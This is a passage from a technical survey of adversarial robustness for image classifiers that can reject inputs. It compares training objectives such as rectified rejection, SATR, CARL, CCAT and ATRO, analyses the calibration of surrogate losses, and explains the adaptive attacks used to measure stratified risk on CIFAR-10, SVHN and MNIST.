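But a lower τ requires a larger correction from the factor. For the wrong answer in this example, the ideal factor drops from 0.6 to 0.36. As τ approaches 0, every confidence approaches 1, and the ideal factor becomes 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The confidence then carries no information, and the factor alone must separate right answers from wrong ones. Pang and colleagues think this wastes useful information, since the training target no longer distinguishes near misses from large errors.

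In their experiments, which changed τ only inside L_RR, a moderate reduction improved accuracy under attack. Under ten-step PGD, accuracy on accepted images was 58.39% at τ = 1, 61.12% at τ = 1/8 and 55.15% at τ = 1/16. The corresponding figures on clean images were 86.91%, 85.18% and 80.22%.

The gain at τ = 1/8 may come from the lower temperature making the classifier itself more accurate on attacked images, rather than from better rejection. The rejector seems to have become slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, fell under attack from 0.776 at τ = 1 to 0.741 at τ = 1/8.

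### When the adversary attacks the factor

The theorem assumes that the factor is accurate at the input the system receives. But an adversary chooses that input, and a neural network computes the factor, so a perturbation can raise the factor just as it can raise the probability of a wrong class. Suppose the classifier assigns a perturbed 60 sign a probability of 0.9 for the class 100. At most 0.1 is left for 60, so the ideal factor is at most 0.11. If the same perturbation raises the learned factor to 0.8, the rectified confidence is 0.72 and the system accepts the wrong answer. The theorem doesn't apply in this case because the factor is off by about 0.69, more than any ξ below 1 allows.

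Pang and colleagues write that separability prevents adversaries from fooling the predicted label and the rectified confidence at once. This is true only at inputs where the factor has stayed accurate, and an adversary can make the factor worse than a random guess. They note that any factor better than a random guess at an input has some ξ below 1 there. A constant guess of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, which gives ξ = 1, but separability would then require a confidence above 1, which is impossible.

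The plots of attacked test images show right and wrong answers on opposite sides of 1/2. They aren't independent evidence, because the filter for each image uses the actual value of ξ, calculated with the true label, and the theorem guarantees that right and wrong answers passing this filter will separate. The number of images that pass is more informative. At the ordinary temperature, about three in ten of the 10,000 attacked images passed. Fewer than 200 of those were wrong answers, although the network misclassified more than 4,000 attacked images. At the most favourable temperature tested, about half of the images passed.

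Pang and colleagues nevertheless argue that a network can learn an accurate factor, and they support this by treating the task as classification. Dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width ξ/2 gives 2/ξ classes, and a network that picks the right interval for A* is off by at most ξ/2. For ξ = 0.1, there are 20 classes. (Intervals based on ratios give a different count. The theorem uses the smaller of the two, which is normally 2/ξ for small errors on these datasets.) A model that gets 90% on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 might get 70% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset. They therefore expect about 70% to 90% of test images to satisfy the condition for ξ = 0.1.

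This is a heuristic, as they partly acknowledge when they say that problems with more classes are usually, but not necessarily, harder. The number of classes is a poor guide to how hard they are to tell apart. The classes in CIFAR-100 are kinds of object, while the intervals describe how badly another part of the same network has failed, which may not be visible in the image. The intervals could also be easier to tell apart than ordinary classes, since they are ordered and every right answer belongs in the top one.

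The range of 70% to 90% also comes from accuracy on clean images. For a factor that stays accurate throughout the budget, Pang and colleagues say the right comparison is with certified classifiers, which do much worse. By this analogy, a robust factor with ξ = 0.1 would be harder to learn than a robust CIFAR-10 classifier, which has only ten classes to deal with. A larger ξ makes the factor easier to learn but requires more confidence:

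| ξ | Permitted error in the factor | Confidence required | Classes in the equivalent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.526 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.556 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.833 | 3 |

An adversarially trained network typically gives its right answers a confidence of 0.6 to 0.7, so ξ can be as high as about 0.33 to 0.57, or four to six classes, before the confidence threshold starts to reject typical right answers. The argument therefore has some force, but it doesn't show that four intervals are easy to tell apart under attack. Tramèr's conversion of a robust detector into a classifier that is robust at half the radius is a reason to expect that they aren't.

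### Results on CIFAR-10

In their main comparisons, Pang and colleagues use the rectified confidence alone, with a single threshold that keeps at least 95% of correct answers. The experiments therefore test whether the trained score is useful, but they don't test the theorem's two-threshold rule.

They trained ResNet-18 networks against ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested them with 100-step PGD from ten random starts. The table gives accuracy on accepted images. PGD and TRADES training did not include perturbations of the size in the 16/255 column or the kind in the l2 column.

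| Training and score | Clean | l∞, 8/255 | l∞, 16/255 | l2, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% | 69.10% |
| PGD, rectified | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% | 70.24% |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.07% | 57.62% | 37.55% | 67.88% |
| TRADES, rectified | 86.47% | 58.52% | 38.06% | 68.97% |
| CCAT, confidence | 92.44% | 51.68% | 45.12% | 67.07% |
| CCAT, rectified | 94.12% | 53.89% | 48.02% | 67.98% |

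With PGD training, rectified rejection improves accuracy at 8/255 by 0.91 percentage points. This difference alone is weak evidence, because sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point for each figure and retraining a network would add more variation. The rectified score is higher in all twelve comparisons, which makes a small real improvement more likely, but those comparisons come from only three pairs of training runs. About 42% of the accepted answers at 8/255 are still wrong. The true-confidence threshold reached 88.75% under a slightly weaker attack, so the learned score achieves very little of the possible gain.

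The small improvement may not depend on using the factor at test time. In an ablation under ten-step PGD, the rectified score gave 58.39%, while a variant labelled "RR (Con.)" gave 58.49% and did slightly better on clean images. This variant appears to be the same network with a threshold on its plain confidence. If it is, the extra loss mainly improved the classifier and its confidence during training, perhaps by directly reducing the confidence of wrong answers, and a developer could discard the factor after training. Learning the factor without multiplying it by the confidence gave only 56.97%, so the confidence is useful.

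Pang and colleagues also tested the rejectors on images with ordinary damage such as frost, fog and blur. The theory doesn't depend on why a prediction is wrong, so the method should help on these images too. With TRADES training, the method beat plain confidence on all ten kinds of damage they list, by margins from 0.02 points for fog to 2.57 points for frost.

They report that the method helps more on CIFAR-100, which would fit their argument that the factor's difficulty depends on ξ and not on the number of labels. However, its advantage over energy-based detection, which computes its score from all of the network's class scores, was smaller on CIFAR-100. Under 1,000 steps of PGD, rectified rejection beat energy-based detection by 1.45 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.13 points on CIFAR-100.

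### Stronger attacks and a misleading 84%

The choice of attack can affect accuracy far more than the choice of score. With rectified rejection, the CCAT network had an accuracy of 53.89% under PGD but 36.48% under a multi-target attack, which tries each wrong class separately. With plain confidence, its accuracy fell similarly, from 51.68% to 34.21%.

One result seems to contradict this. Under AutoAttack, the network with rectified rejection correctly classified 48.62% of all images but 84.32% of those it accepted. The latter figure is 26 points higher than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the stronger attack.

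The two figures aren't comparable, because the attacks return different images when they fail. PGD returns a perturbed image whether or not the prediction has changed. AutoAttack returns the clean image if no perturbation it tries changes the prediction. All the correctly classified images in the AutoAttack test are therefore clean, and they are also the hardest to attack, so they tend to have high scores. The rejector only has to distinguish these from successfully attacked images and from clean images that the network gets wrong. If 95% of the right answers pass the threshold, an accuracy of 84.32% means that the rejector accepts about 46 right and 9 wrong answers per 100 images. The rejector's task is much harder if an adversary perturbs every image, including those whose class won't change.

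AutoAttack and ordinary PGD also ignore the rejector. Pang and colleagues therefore designed five attacks that target the classifier and the factor together, each with 500 steps and ten restarts. Some maximise the classifier's loss plus a multiple η of log R, to find wrong answers with high rectified confidence. Others replace log R with the factor's training loss L_RR, which directly attacks the factor's accuracy, an assumption of the theorem. Pang and colleagues varied η to find the most damaging balance between the two terms.

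Plain confidence on a PGD-trained network achieved between 52.19% and 56.73% against comparable attacks, depending on the objective. Pang and colleagues report that rectified rejection still outperformed the baselines. Chen and colleagues later attacked both scores and found that rectified rejection did slightly worse than plain confidence, with robust accuracy with detection of 48.8% compared to 50.0%.

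Pang and colleagues also searched for the smallest l2 perturbation that would defeat each system. Fooling only the classifier took a perturbation of 0.87 with rectified rejection and 0.85 with energy-based detection. Fooling both the classifier and the rejector took 3.28 with rectified rejection and 2.42 with energy-based detection. These larger distances exaggerate the protection a user would get, because an attack counted as successful only if the rejector's score was above the median for the training set, a threshold that would reject half of the training images. A system that must accept 95% of correct answers needs a lower threshold, which a smaller perturbation may pass.

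### What the objective leaves out at small radii

The training objective uses a single radius, the full budget. It does not include an inner radius or the distance between the original point and the attacked point.

The rejector's loss, L_RR, also never rewards accepting an input. Suppose the adversary changes a 60 sign by only 2/255, and the classifier still answers 60 but with a true confidence of 0.45. A perfect factor leaves the rectified confidence at 0.45, and L_RR is as low as it can be. If the developer's threshold is 0.5, the system rejects the image. At a budget of 8/255 and α = 0.25, the stratified risk counts this rejection as an error, but L_RR does not penalize it.

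The classifier may still accept many slightly perturbed images, because the classification loss raises the probability of the correct class and small perturbations usually reduce that probability less than large ones. The developer can also lower the confidence threshold to accept more of these images. But the same threshold applies to every image, whatever the size of the perturbation, so lowering it also lets through more wrong predictions at larger perturbations within the budget.

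## Choosing a training objective that prices rejection

Rectified rejection does not penalize the sign reader for rejecting a "speed limit 60" sign that an adversary has changed by only 2/255. Other training objectives may penalize this rejection as much as the stratified risk does at α = 0.25, penalize it less or not at all, or even penalize the reader for answering.

### A loss with two radii

The six researchers who developed CPR had earlier tried to build the inner radius into training. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers With a Reject Option* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2022) proposed stratified adversarial training with rejection (SATR). SATR trains a network to classify small perturbations correctly and lets it reject larger ones that it can't classify.

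The definition of the stratified risk suggests how a loss of this kind can work. Let the network output a probability p_⊥ for rejection alongside its class probabilities, so that all of them add up to 1. Replacing the two conditions in the risk with logarithms gives

For an input x with label y, the training loss is L = max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ αε of [ −log p_y(x′) ] + max over ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ ε of [ −log( p_y(x″) + p_⊥(x″) ) ]. The first term penalizes rejection of perturbations within αε, because only probability on the correct class y reduces it. The second term covers perturbations up to ε, and probability on either the correct class or the reject option ⊥ reduces it.

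The inner term is small only if the network gives the correct class a high probability throughout the inner radius. The outer term is small if the correct class and rejection together get a high probability, however it is split between them. Suppose that after a change of 2/255 the sign reader gives 0.2 to 60, the correct class, 0.7 to rejection and 0.1 to 100. The inner term is then at least 1.61, because −log 0.2 = 1.61. If the reader produces the same output only after a change of 8/255, the image adds 0.11, because 0.2 + 0.7 = 0.9 and −log 0.9 = 0.11.

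The outer term can penalize dangerous mistakes too little. If the reader assigns probability 0.34 to 100 and 0.33 each to 60 and rejection, it outputs 100 instead of rejecting, yet the outer term is only 0.42. A developer may need to give this term extra weight. The program also has to run two attacks on every batch, one at each radius, which roughly doubles the time adversarial training spends on attacks.

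Training with a fixed α fits the network to one requirement before anyone knows who will use it. If the developer has a ramp loss in mind, the training program could instead draw a new α for each batch, using the same weights that turn the risk curve into the total robust loss. For the squared ramp, α would have density 2(1 − α) and mean 1/3.

In image experiments, Chen and colleagues found SATR more robust than adversarial training with a confidence threshold. Their later method, CPR, nevertheless leaves the training objective unchanged. They compare CPR with five other methods but not with SATR, so their results don't show whether a rejection penalty in the training loss works better than a consistency check after training.

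### Free rejection of perturbed inputs

Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which Laidlaw and Feizi proposed alongside their boundary band, trains a classifier together with the region in which it should abstain. They assume that in many safety-critical applications an abstention is less harmful than a wrong answer. Their objective makes the trade-off between accuracy and robustness explicit by counting rejected clean inputs against accuracy while not penalizing the rejection of perturbed ones.

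Measurements of the boundary band show what the trade-off can favor if a developer simply adds the share of clean images that the classifier rejects or misclassifies to the share on which an adversary can cause an accepted mistake.

| Band | Clean images rejected or misclassified | Accepted mistakes under attack | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 50.9% | 73.8 |
| 4/255 | 37.1% | 29.2% | 66.3 |
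| 8/255 | 50.3% | 11.7% | 62.0 |

The sum is lowest for the widest band, but the stratified risk at α = 0 is lower for the narrower band. They differ because the stratified risk counts each image at most once. Many images already fail when clean, so turning their accepted mistakes into rejections lowers the sum, but the images still count as failures in the stratified risk. A developer could reduce the weight on accepted mistakes, and at weights below about 0.75 the sum is lower for the 4/255 band than for the 8/255 band. But the sum would still not penalize rejections at 1/255.

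Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) add rejection to the network as an extra class. For a perturbed image, their loss takes the smaller of two penalties, one for failing to predict the correct class and one for failing to predict the reject class, so either prediction keeps the loss low. Each penalty compares its class only with the wrong classes, so the correct and reject classes are never compared with each other.

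Suppose the sign reader assigns probability 0.45 to 60, 0.50 to rejection and 0.05 to 100. With rejection left out, 60 has 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 of the remaining probability, for a penalty of 0.105. With 60 left out, rejection has 0.50/0.55 ≈ 0.909, for a penalty of 0.095. The loss is the smaller of the two penalties. The reader rejects the sign, and the loss does almost nothing to discourage this in training, whether the adversary moved the image by two steps or by eight.

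This design has the advantage of allowing proofs. A wrong class i wins only if its score z_i is higher than both the correct class's score z_y and the reject class's score z_⊥. An accepted mistake is therefore impossible if, for every wrong class i,

max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of min( z_i − z_y, z_i − z_⊥ ) < 0.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues bound this quantity with interval bound propagation, which passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer and calculates limits on each output. The condition doesn't restrict where the network may reject. A developer can penalize rejection within the inner radius by also requiring z_y to exceed every other score there, including z_⊥. An input that meets both conditions can't count as an error in the stratified risk at that α. Adding an ordinary robust loss at the full budget would be cruder, because it would penalize a rejection at 8/255 as much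 as one at 1/255.

### Training the network to lose confidence

If the training objective doesn't penalize rejection, a right answer and a rejection give the same loss. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT), by David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, goes further and trains the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows. The classifier then rejects inputs whose confidence falls below a threshold.

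The program trains on clean images in the usual way. It also searches for the perturbation δ that gives any wrong class the highest probability, and it trains the network to output a mixture on that image:

target = λ · (all probability on the correct class) + (1 − λ) · (equal probability on every class), where λ = (1 − min{1, ‖δ‖/ε})^ρ.

The exponent ρ controls how quickly the target probability for the correct class falls as the perturbation grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. With ten classes and a budget of 8/255, that probability is as follows.

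| Change to the image | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1/255 | 89% | 79% | 34% |
| 2/255 | 78% | 61% | 15% |
| 4/255 | 55% | 33% | 10% |
| 8/255 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At 2/255 with ρ = 10, the loss penalizes a confident correct answer. A network that gives 95% to the correct class and splits the rest equally has a cross-entropy of 4.42 against the target, compared with 2.29 for a network that matches the target by giving the correct class 15%. Any reasonable threshold would reject an image classified with only 15% confidence.

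This explains much of CCAT's tendency to reject MNIST images after changes of 0.02 or less. With ρ = 10 and a training budget of 0.3, the target confidence at 0.02 is already down to about 55%. A threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean digits is probably well above that, so the network was behaving roughly as its loss trained it to. The weakness that the attack on CCAT exposed therefore came more from the choice of objective than from a failure of training.

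Chen and colleagues describe CCAT as aiming to generalize to attacks not used in training. If the network's confidence has fallen until it gives every class equal probability at the edge of the perturbation budget, it may stay low further out, which would let the system reject larger perturbations too. Adversarial training with hard labels trains the network to stay confident up to the edge and doesn't specify how it should behave beyond it.

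The fading weight λ is the same function of distance as the ramp rejection loss, with ρ in place of t. Under a ramp with t = 10, which corresponds to ρ = 10, rejecting the sign after a change of 2/255 incurs a loss of only 0.056. Someone who wants to avoid such rejections could choose ρ = 2 and a threshold of 0.5, which lies below the 61% target at 2/255 and above the 33% target at 4/255. But the network then has to recognize the sign reliably at 2/255, which is the hard part of adversarial training. The training attacks also have to include small perturbations, because if every attack used the whole perturbation budget, λ would always be 0 and ρ would have no effect.

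### A fixed cost at every distance

ATRO, by Kato, Cui and Fukuhara, assigns the same loss, c, to rejecting a perturbed input wherever it lies within the perturbation budget. It trains a classifier h and a rejector r for a two-class problem. The sign of h(x) predicts the correct class y, which is +1 or −1, and the system rejects x if r(x) is zero or negative. Misclassifying an accepted input incurs a loss of 1. The adversary looks for the perturbation that maximizes the loss, so training hardens the classifier and the rejector together.

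For the image at 2/255, the objectives compare as follows.

| Objective | Rejecting the clean image | Rejecting it at 2/255 | Rejecting it at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified, α = 0.25 | Full cost | Full cost | Free |
| ATRO | c | c | c |
| CARL | Counts against accuracy | Free | Free |
| Extra class, smaller-penalty term | Not covered | Free | Free |
| CCAT, ρ = 10 | Loss favors confidence | Loss favors low confidence | Loss favors low confidence |

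Neither the true loss in ATRO nor the stratified risk is suitable for gradient descent. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every decision the same, so the gradient is zero. Training needs a surrogate, a smoother loss that the program minimises in place of the true one. ATRO uses the maximum hinge loss,

max{ 1 + ½(r(x) − y·h(x)), c(1 − β·r(x)), 0 },

where β is a positive constant. The left-hand term is at least 1 whenever the system accepts a wrong class, since r is then positive and y·h is not. The middle term is at least c whenever the system rejects. The loss is zero only if the system is right and accepts with something to spare.

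If h and r are linear, with weight vectors w and u, the program can calculate the worst perturbation exactly. A perturbation of size ε can raise r − y·h by at most ε‖u − yw‖∗, where ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm, which for l∞ perturbations is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries. The worst perturbation therefore adds the same amount for every example of a given class.

Kato and colleagues prove a generalization bound for such linear models, which limits how far the average loss on new inputs can exceed the average loss on the training set. The bound is possible partly because the allowance is fixed, so the adversary doesn't add a new complication for each training example. With n examples and a limit on the size of the weights, the extra gap caused by the adversary shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

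The same calculation works with an inner radius. Charge the full cost for rejections, and let the adversary use αε when it seeks one:

max{ 1 + ½( r(x) − y·h(x) + ε‖u − yw‖∗ ), 1 − r(x) + αε‖u‖∗, 0 }.

This surrogate is at least 1 on every input that counts as an error in the stratified risk. The middle term is at least 1 if the adversary can cause a rejection within αε, and the left-hand term is at least 1 if it can cause an accepted mistake within ε. The average of the surrogate therefore bounds the stratified risk from above, and the usual arguments for linear models with bounded inputs and weights extend that bound to new data. The surrogate is also convex in the weights, so an optimiser won't get stuck in a poor local minimum.

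An upper limit can be loose, however. The weights with the lowest surrogate loss may have a higher stratified risk than other weights would.

### What calibration requires

Calibration is the property that rules this out one input at a time. Take an input x that belongs to class +1 with probability η and to class −1 otherwise. If the classifier gives it a score f(x), a loss ℓ that depends on y·f(x) has the expected value

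C_ℓ(f(x), η) = η·ℓ(f(x)) + (1 − η)·ℓ(−f(x)).

A surrogate is calibrated if nearly minimising it also nearly minimises the true loss. Formally, for every tolerance a > 0 there must be some b > 0 such that any score whose expected surrogate loss is within b of the lowest possible has an expected true loss within a of the lowest possible. The same b must work for every η and every classifier in the family. Shah and colleagues note that for a restricted family, such as linear classifiers, calibration is necessary but not sufficient for this guarantee to hold on average over all inputs.

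The analysis covers linear classifiers with weights of length 1, on inputs within distance 1 of the origin. The classifier rejects when its score is between −ρ and ρ, a rejection has a loss of d < 1/2, and the adversary can shift the score by up to γ. Suppose d = 0.2 and the two classes are equally likely. The expected loss is 0.2 for a score well inside the rejected band and 0.5 for a score well outside it. It rises to 0.6 for a score within γ of the band's edge, because the adversary can force a rejection if the score has the correct sign and a wrong prediction if it has the wrong sign.

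The scores near the edges are therefore the ones to avoid, but Shah and colleagues prove that no convex surrogate reliably avoids them. As η rises from 0.5 towards 1, the best decision is to reject until η passes 1 − d, and then to answer +1. The score that minimizes a calibrated surrogate's expected loss must jump from inside the band to outside it at the same point. When η = 1 − d, scores on both sides of the edge minimize the expected loss. A convex curve with two lowest points is flat between them, so the scores at the edge minimize the loss too.

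The generalised hinge loss, an established convex loss for rejection without an adversary, shows this in numbers. For d = 0.2 it equals 1 − 4z when z = y·f(x) is negative, 1 − z when z is between 0 and 1, and 0 above 1. At η = 0.8, a score s between 0 and 1 has an expected loss of

0.8(1 − s) + 0.2(1 + 4s) = 1,

whatever s is. With no adversary this does no harm, because rejecting and answering both have a true expected loss of 0.2. Now let ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0.1. A score of 0.5 has a true expected loss of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36, nearly twice that of a score of 0.2 or 0.8, and the surrogate can't tell them apart.

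In 2020, Han Bao and colleagues worked around the problem for robust classification without rejection. They used surrogates whose expected loss is quasi-concave, meaning that it never dips between two higher points and so is lowest at one of the ends. Shah and colleagues show that this approach fails when the classifier can reject. When the classes are equally likely, the right decision is to reject, so the expected loss has to dip in the middle.

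They propose the shifted double ramp loss and the shifted double sigmoid loss instead. For a linear classifier, the true loss under attack is a staircase with two steps:

(1 − d)·1{ y·f(x) < −ρ + γ } + d·1{ y·f(x) ≤ ρ + γ }.

The adversary only shifts both steps to the right by γ. The double ramp replaces each step with a straight slope, and the double sigmoid replaces it with an S-shaped curve. Both keep the dip in the middle and the raised edges, but neither is convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. The evidence for them is still thin. Shah and colleagues checked the calibration conditions empirically rather than proving them, and trained the classifiers on a synthetic dataset.

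### When the cost falls with distance

Part of this analysis depends on assigning a loss of d to every rejection, including that of a clean input, whereas the stratified risk assigns the full loss of 1 to rejecting a clean input. For a linear classifier with unit-norm weights and l2 perturbations, let m = y·f(x) be the signed distance from the boundary, positive when the answer is right. The adversary can cause an accepted mistake if m < ε − ρ, and a rejection within the inner radius if m ≤ ρ + αε. Either counts as an error, so the loss has a single step, at the larger of the two values.

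With a budget of 8, α = 0.25 and ρ = 3, both values are 5. An input at distance 4 has a loss of 1, and an input at distance 6 has a loss of 0. With a fixed cost d, the loss would be 1 below 5, d from 5 to 11, and 0 beyond 11. Shah and colleagues' surrogates have to reproduce the middle range, which is missing here. Their region of safe rejection is also missing, because it requires ρ to be at least as large as the budget, and the best ρ for the stratified risk, (1 − α)ε/2, is never more than half the budget.

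Convex surrogates still fail, for a simpler reason. When the two classes are equally likely, the expected value of a convex surrogate is the same at s and −s, so a score of 0 minimizes it, though perhaps not uniquely. At that score, the classifier rejects the clean input, for a loss of 1. A score far enough from 0 to withstand the attack would be right half the time, for an expected loss of 0.5. The same argument applies to any ramp with ℓ(0) = 1, including the squared one, as long as some inputs lie far enough out for an answer to be worth giving.

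The result against quasi-concave surrogates doesn't carry over to the step loss. It relied on rejection being the best decision for an ambiguous input, which is never the case when ℓ(0) = 1. Because the loss has a single step, the stratified loss for fixed ρ equals the ordinary robust loss at radius max{ρ + αε, ε − ρ}, apart from ties at the edge. Bao and colleagues' positive results for linear classifiers should therefore apply at that radius.

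A ramp is harder, because its loss has both a jump and a slope. In the example with ρ = 3, the linear ramp's loss is 1 up to a distance of 5, where it drops to 0.75, and then declines steadily to 0 at 11. A surrogate that is calibrated for one step needn't be calibrated for this shape. Shah and colleagues describe theirs as the first calibration analysis of rejection under attack, and note that neither Kato and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues had attempted one.

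The failures of convex surrogates arise at inputs whose class is uncertain, which means near even odds for the stratified loss and near η = 1 − d or η = d for a fixed cost. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have an obvious label, and adversarial training with cross-entropy, which is convex in the scores, works reasonably well on them. These failures matter more in applications such as medical imaging, where experts looking at the same picture may disagree. The theorems cover only two classes and linear scores, so they do not apply to deep networks. Whichever surrogate developers train with, they should choose α, ρ and the weights on the terms based on the stratified risk measured on validation images, not on the training loss.

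## Attacking at both radii and comparing methods

To measure the stratified risk, a developer has to search for two kinds of failure around each test image. An inner attack searches within the inner radius αε for an image that the classifier rejects, and an outer attack searches within the whole budget ε for an image that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. A single search can't find both kinds well, because an attack usually causes a rejection by lowering the classifier's confidence, while a wrong answer gets past most rejectors only if the classifier is confident in it.

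### The test procedure

Chen and colleagues run several attacks of each kind as an ensemble and count an image as a failure if any of them succeeds. A developer can organise such a test in four steps:

1. Set the rejection threshold or consistency radius on validation images, then leave it alone.
2. Run every outer attack on every test image. An image on which one succeeds fails at all values of α.
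3. For each α, run every inner attack on the remaining images. An image on which one succeeds fails at that α and at all larger ones. At α = 0, it is enough to check whether the classifier rejects the clean image.
4. Divide the number of failed images by the number tested.

Suppose the outer attacks succeed on 400 of 1,000 images, and the inner attacks at α = 0.25 find rejections for another 30. The measured risk at 0.25 is then 0.43.

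Chen and colleagues' own attacks are versions of PGD with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction over into the next. Each search takes 200 steps. They run one search from the clean image and five from random points at varying distances from it, then repeat all six with two other step sizes. For each step size, they keep the point with the highest value of the attack's objective and check whether it succeeds. A stricter test would check every point each search reaches, since a point with a lower value can succeed where the highest one fails.

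### What each attack maximises

An ordinary attack lowers the probability of the correct class, which can produce mistakes that a rejector catches. Suppose the sign reader rejects any answer with a confidence below 0.6. One perturbation of a "speed limit 60" sign reduces the probability of 60 to 0.05, gives 0.35 to 100 and spreads the rest over other signs, so the reader rejects the image. Another perturbation leaves 60 with 0.30 but gives 100 a probability of 0.65, so the reader accepts the wrong answer. The ordinary attack selects the first perturbation because it lowers the probability of 60 further, even though only the second causes an error that the reader accepts.

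Chen and colleagues therefore wrote separate objectives for each rejector. In the table, z is the perturbed image, p_j(z) is the probability of class j, c(z) is the confidence, and A(z) is the learned factor in rectified rejection. T(z) is the point where CPR's search for a different prediction ends.

| Rejector | Inner attack maximises | Outer attack maximises, for each wrong class j |
|---|---|---|
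| Confidence threshold, including CCAT | −log c(z) | log p_j(z) |
| Extra reject class | log p_⊥(z) | log p_j(z) |
| Rectified confidence | −log A(z) − log c(z) | log A(z) + log p_j(z) |
| CPR | One of three objectives (below) | log p_j(z) + log p_j(T(z)) |

The outer attacks run once for each wrong class (nine times on CIFAR-10) and keep the result with the highest value. Pang and colleagues' rectified rejection multiplies the confidence by a factor, so the attack has to raise that factor and the probability of the wrong class together.

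The confidence c(z) is the largest of ten probabilities, and the class that has it can change in the middle of an attack. To avoid abrupt changes in the gradient, Chen and colleagues replace the largest class score with a smooth approximation,

max over i of sᵢ ≈ (1/τ) · log Σ exp(τ·sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the score of class i before the softmax. They set τ to 100. With ten classes, the approximation is then too high by at most log(10)/100, or about 0.023.

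CPR rejects an image when the predictions at z and T(z) differ. One inner attack lowers the confidence at z, since CPR's search can easily overturn a low-confidence prediction. Another lowers the confidence at both z and T(z). The third tries each class j in turn and maximises log p_j(z) − log p_j(T(z)), so that the network predicts j at z but not after the search. The outer attack in the table instead looks for a wrong class that stays probable at both points, so that the prediction passes CPR's check.

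### Following gradients through CPR's search

An attack that includes T(z) in its objective needs to know how T(z) changes as z changes. For a loss ℓ, the chain rule gives

∇ℓ(T(z)) = J_T(z)ᵀ · ∇ℓ(u), with the right-hand gradient taken at u = T(z).

The Jacobian J_T(z) measures how much each colour value of T(z) changes when each colour value of z changes. On CIFAR-10, T(z) is the result of ten PGD steps and has no formula that the attack could differentiate, so Chen and colleagues use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs CPR's full search to find T(z), but treats the Jacobian as the identity matrix when calculating the gradient, as if T(z) always changed by the same amount as z. It therefore computes the gradient at T(z) and applies it to z.

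Chen and colleagues justify using the identity matrix by noting that the small consistency radius keeps T(z) close to z. A better justification is that CPR's steps use only the signs of the gradients, so the displacement from z to T(z) depends only on those signs. If z changes too little to flip any of them, T(z) moves by exactly the same amount as z, so the identity matrix is correct.

But real attack steps aren't that small. Ten search steps on 3,072 colour values involve 30,720 signs, and a single attack step probably flips many of them. T(z) then jumps in a way the gradient can't predict. Florian Tramèr and three colleagues warn in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that BPDA works only on functions that are already almost differentiable. They also found that objectives with several terms can be hard to optimise. CPR's outer attack has both problems, so it may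 miss accepted mistakes.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. Nine wrong classes, three step sizes, six starting points and 200 steps come to 32,400 attack steps per image. Each step includes a full CPR search and two more gradients, so attacking one image takes almost 390,000 gradient computations. This is probably why Chen and colleagues attacked only 1,000 images from each dataset.

### Attacks that underestimate the risk

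AutoAttack, the standard test for classifiers that always answer, succeeds once the predicted class changes. Many of its successful images therefore lie just past the decision boundary, in the band that CPR rejects. Chen and colleagues measured this effect at α = 0, where a rejection counts as an error only if the image is clean. The table shows CPR's accuracy on adversarially trained networks, at budgets of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets.

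| Dataset | AutoAttack | Attack on confidence | Attack through CPR's search | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| SVHN | 64.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.7% | 57.5% | 57.4% | 56.7% |

AutoAttack overestimates CPR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by four percentage points. Most of the drop from 60.7% to 57.4% comes from maximising the probability of a wrong class, which requires no knowledge of CPR. Adding T(z) to the objective lowers accuracy by only another 0.1 points. Either confident mistakes nearly always pass CPR's check, or the approximate gradients contribute little.

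The inner attacks vary more in strength. On an adversarially trained MNIST network at α = 1, the attack on confidence at both points left 12.3% of images unharmed, while the disagreement attack left 65.8%. On a network trained with TRADES, the disagreement attack was the strongest and left only 0.4%. An evaluator who used only one inner attack could have badly overestimated the robustness of one of the two networks.

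Even an attack that takes the rejector into account can be too weak. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, tested CCAT with seven attacks for each norm, using up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps. Because CCAT rejects unconfident mistakes, they maximised the highest probability of any wrong class. Chen and colleagues compared one of these attacks, PGD with backtracking, with their own outer attack. These figures are also accuracies at α = 0.

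| Dataset and budget | PGD with backtracking | Chen and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 88.5% | 83.2% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 85.3% | 75.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 64.1% | 45.3% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 62.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.7% | 27.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 38.2% | 8.8% |

Both attacks try to make the network confident in a wrong class. The older one targets whichever wrong class currently has the highest probability, while the newer one targets each wrong class separately and tries several step sizes. CCAT trains the network to give nearly equal probabilities to all classes on perturbed images, so the leading wrong class early in an attack is probably a poor predictor of which class the network can be made confident in. The newer attack also took about three times as many steps in this comparison, which may account for some of the difference.

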